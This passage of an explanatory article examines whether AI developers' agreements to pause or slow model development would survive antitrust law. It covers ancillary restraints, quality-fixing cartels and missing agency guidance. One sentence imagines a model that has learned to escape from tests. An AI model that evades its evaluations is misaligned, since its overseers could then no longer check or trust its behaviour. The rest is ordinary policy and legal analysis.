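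That describes Amodei's argument for a slowdown rather well, but the cases differ. The engineers banned price competition on every project, safe or not, while developers could limit a pause to models that fail a particular test. Felstead adds that a court might be more lenient because an AI disaster would mostly harm people who never bought the product. That harm is a strong reason for public policy to restrain the developers, but it may be a poor antitrust defence, because courts usually ask what a restraint does to competition and customers. A developer might do better to argue that customers want models that do not break into other companies' systems.

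David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, tried to avoid this question. According to Clubic, he wrote on LinkedIn that agreements to prevent a catastrophic risk increase output and promote competition. He thinks they are protected by the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which lets competitors accept a limit on competition that is secondary to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary for it.

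Suppose two developers build a test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and agree not to release a model until it has been tested. Any delay is a side effect of the testing. If they instead agree not to train a larger model before June, the delay is the purpose of the agreement and the doctrine is unlikely to help. Lawrence's argument covers the first arrangement much better than the second. His claim about output is also harder to prove, since a court would have to compare a certain delay now with a disaster that may never happen.

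John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, thinks the companies made this defence harder by talking about a slowdown. They could have talked about developing safety procedures together, with later releases as a consequence. That wording might have helped in court, but not much if the companies' internal messages showed that slowing down was the aim.

Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and a former deputy head of the Antitrust Division, warned of a different danger. Developers who agreed not to introduce certain safety measures could be accused of manipulating quality, which means agreeing not to improve their products. Clubic gives the example of carmakers that worked together on technology for cleaning exhaust gases, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars.

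The carmakers' cooperation at first benefited the public but later limited that benefit. The same could happen if AI developers wrote a common safety standard and each understood that nobody would exceed it. On this view, a shared minimum is much less worrying than a shared maximum. The clauses that let a developer lower its safeguards when competitors are careless would also be more suspect if developers had adopted them by agreement, though nothing shows that they did. A case over such a safety standard could be easier to bring in Europe, where a concerted practice can break the law even without an agreement.

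### The missing guidance

In 2000, the US Justice Department and the FTC published general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" for collaborations they were unlikely to challenge. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. He later said his colleagues had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment", according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, published on the commentary site aicentral. So although he is suspicious of an exemption, he does not necessarily oppose guidance. The two agencies sought public comments on new guidelines from February to May 2026, but had published no replacement by July.

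Woodward said in September that the administration was considering whether to update a narrower 2014 document on sharing information about cyberattacks. The 2014 document covers technical details, such as the signs of a particular attack and ways to defend against it, but not companies' output or strategic plans. An updated version could make clear that OpenAI may warn Google about a model that has learned to escape from tests, but it would probably not settle whether both companies may then stop training similar models.

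Existing statutes have much the same gap. One law requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and limits successful plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of three times that amount. But it excludes agreements that restrict output. Another, from 2015, exempts sharing information about cyber threats from antitrust law. Felstead suggests that Congress could extend the research law to cover pauses tied to specific dangers, with a time limit and outside review. Congress could also require developers to stop at certain thresholds. They would then be obeying the law and would not need to agree with one another. He does not expect Congress to do either soon.

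Without guidance, companies may avoid even cooperation that a court would allow, because an investigation can last years and require millions of pages of documents. Felstead suggests that fear of an investigation may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only the models that the other had already released in 2025. This fear evidently did not stop their chief executives from discussing a slowdown in public a year later, though they may have felt safer doing so than talking in private.

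In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the anonymous views of antitrust experts the Chamber had consulted. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another doubted that the agencies could weigh safety against competition, because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

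Several of them suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. American Airlines received a similar assurance in 1994 after sending the government a list of examples. A letter would not stop subscribers from suing, but a court might find it persuasive. To get one, the developers would have to explain exactly what they wanted to agree on, including who would pause, when and for how long. None of the developers gave that much detail in September.
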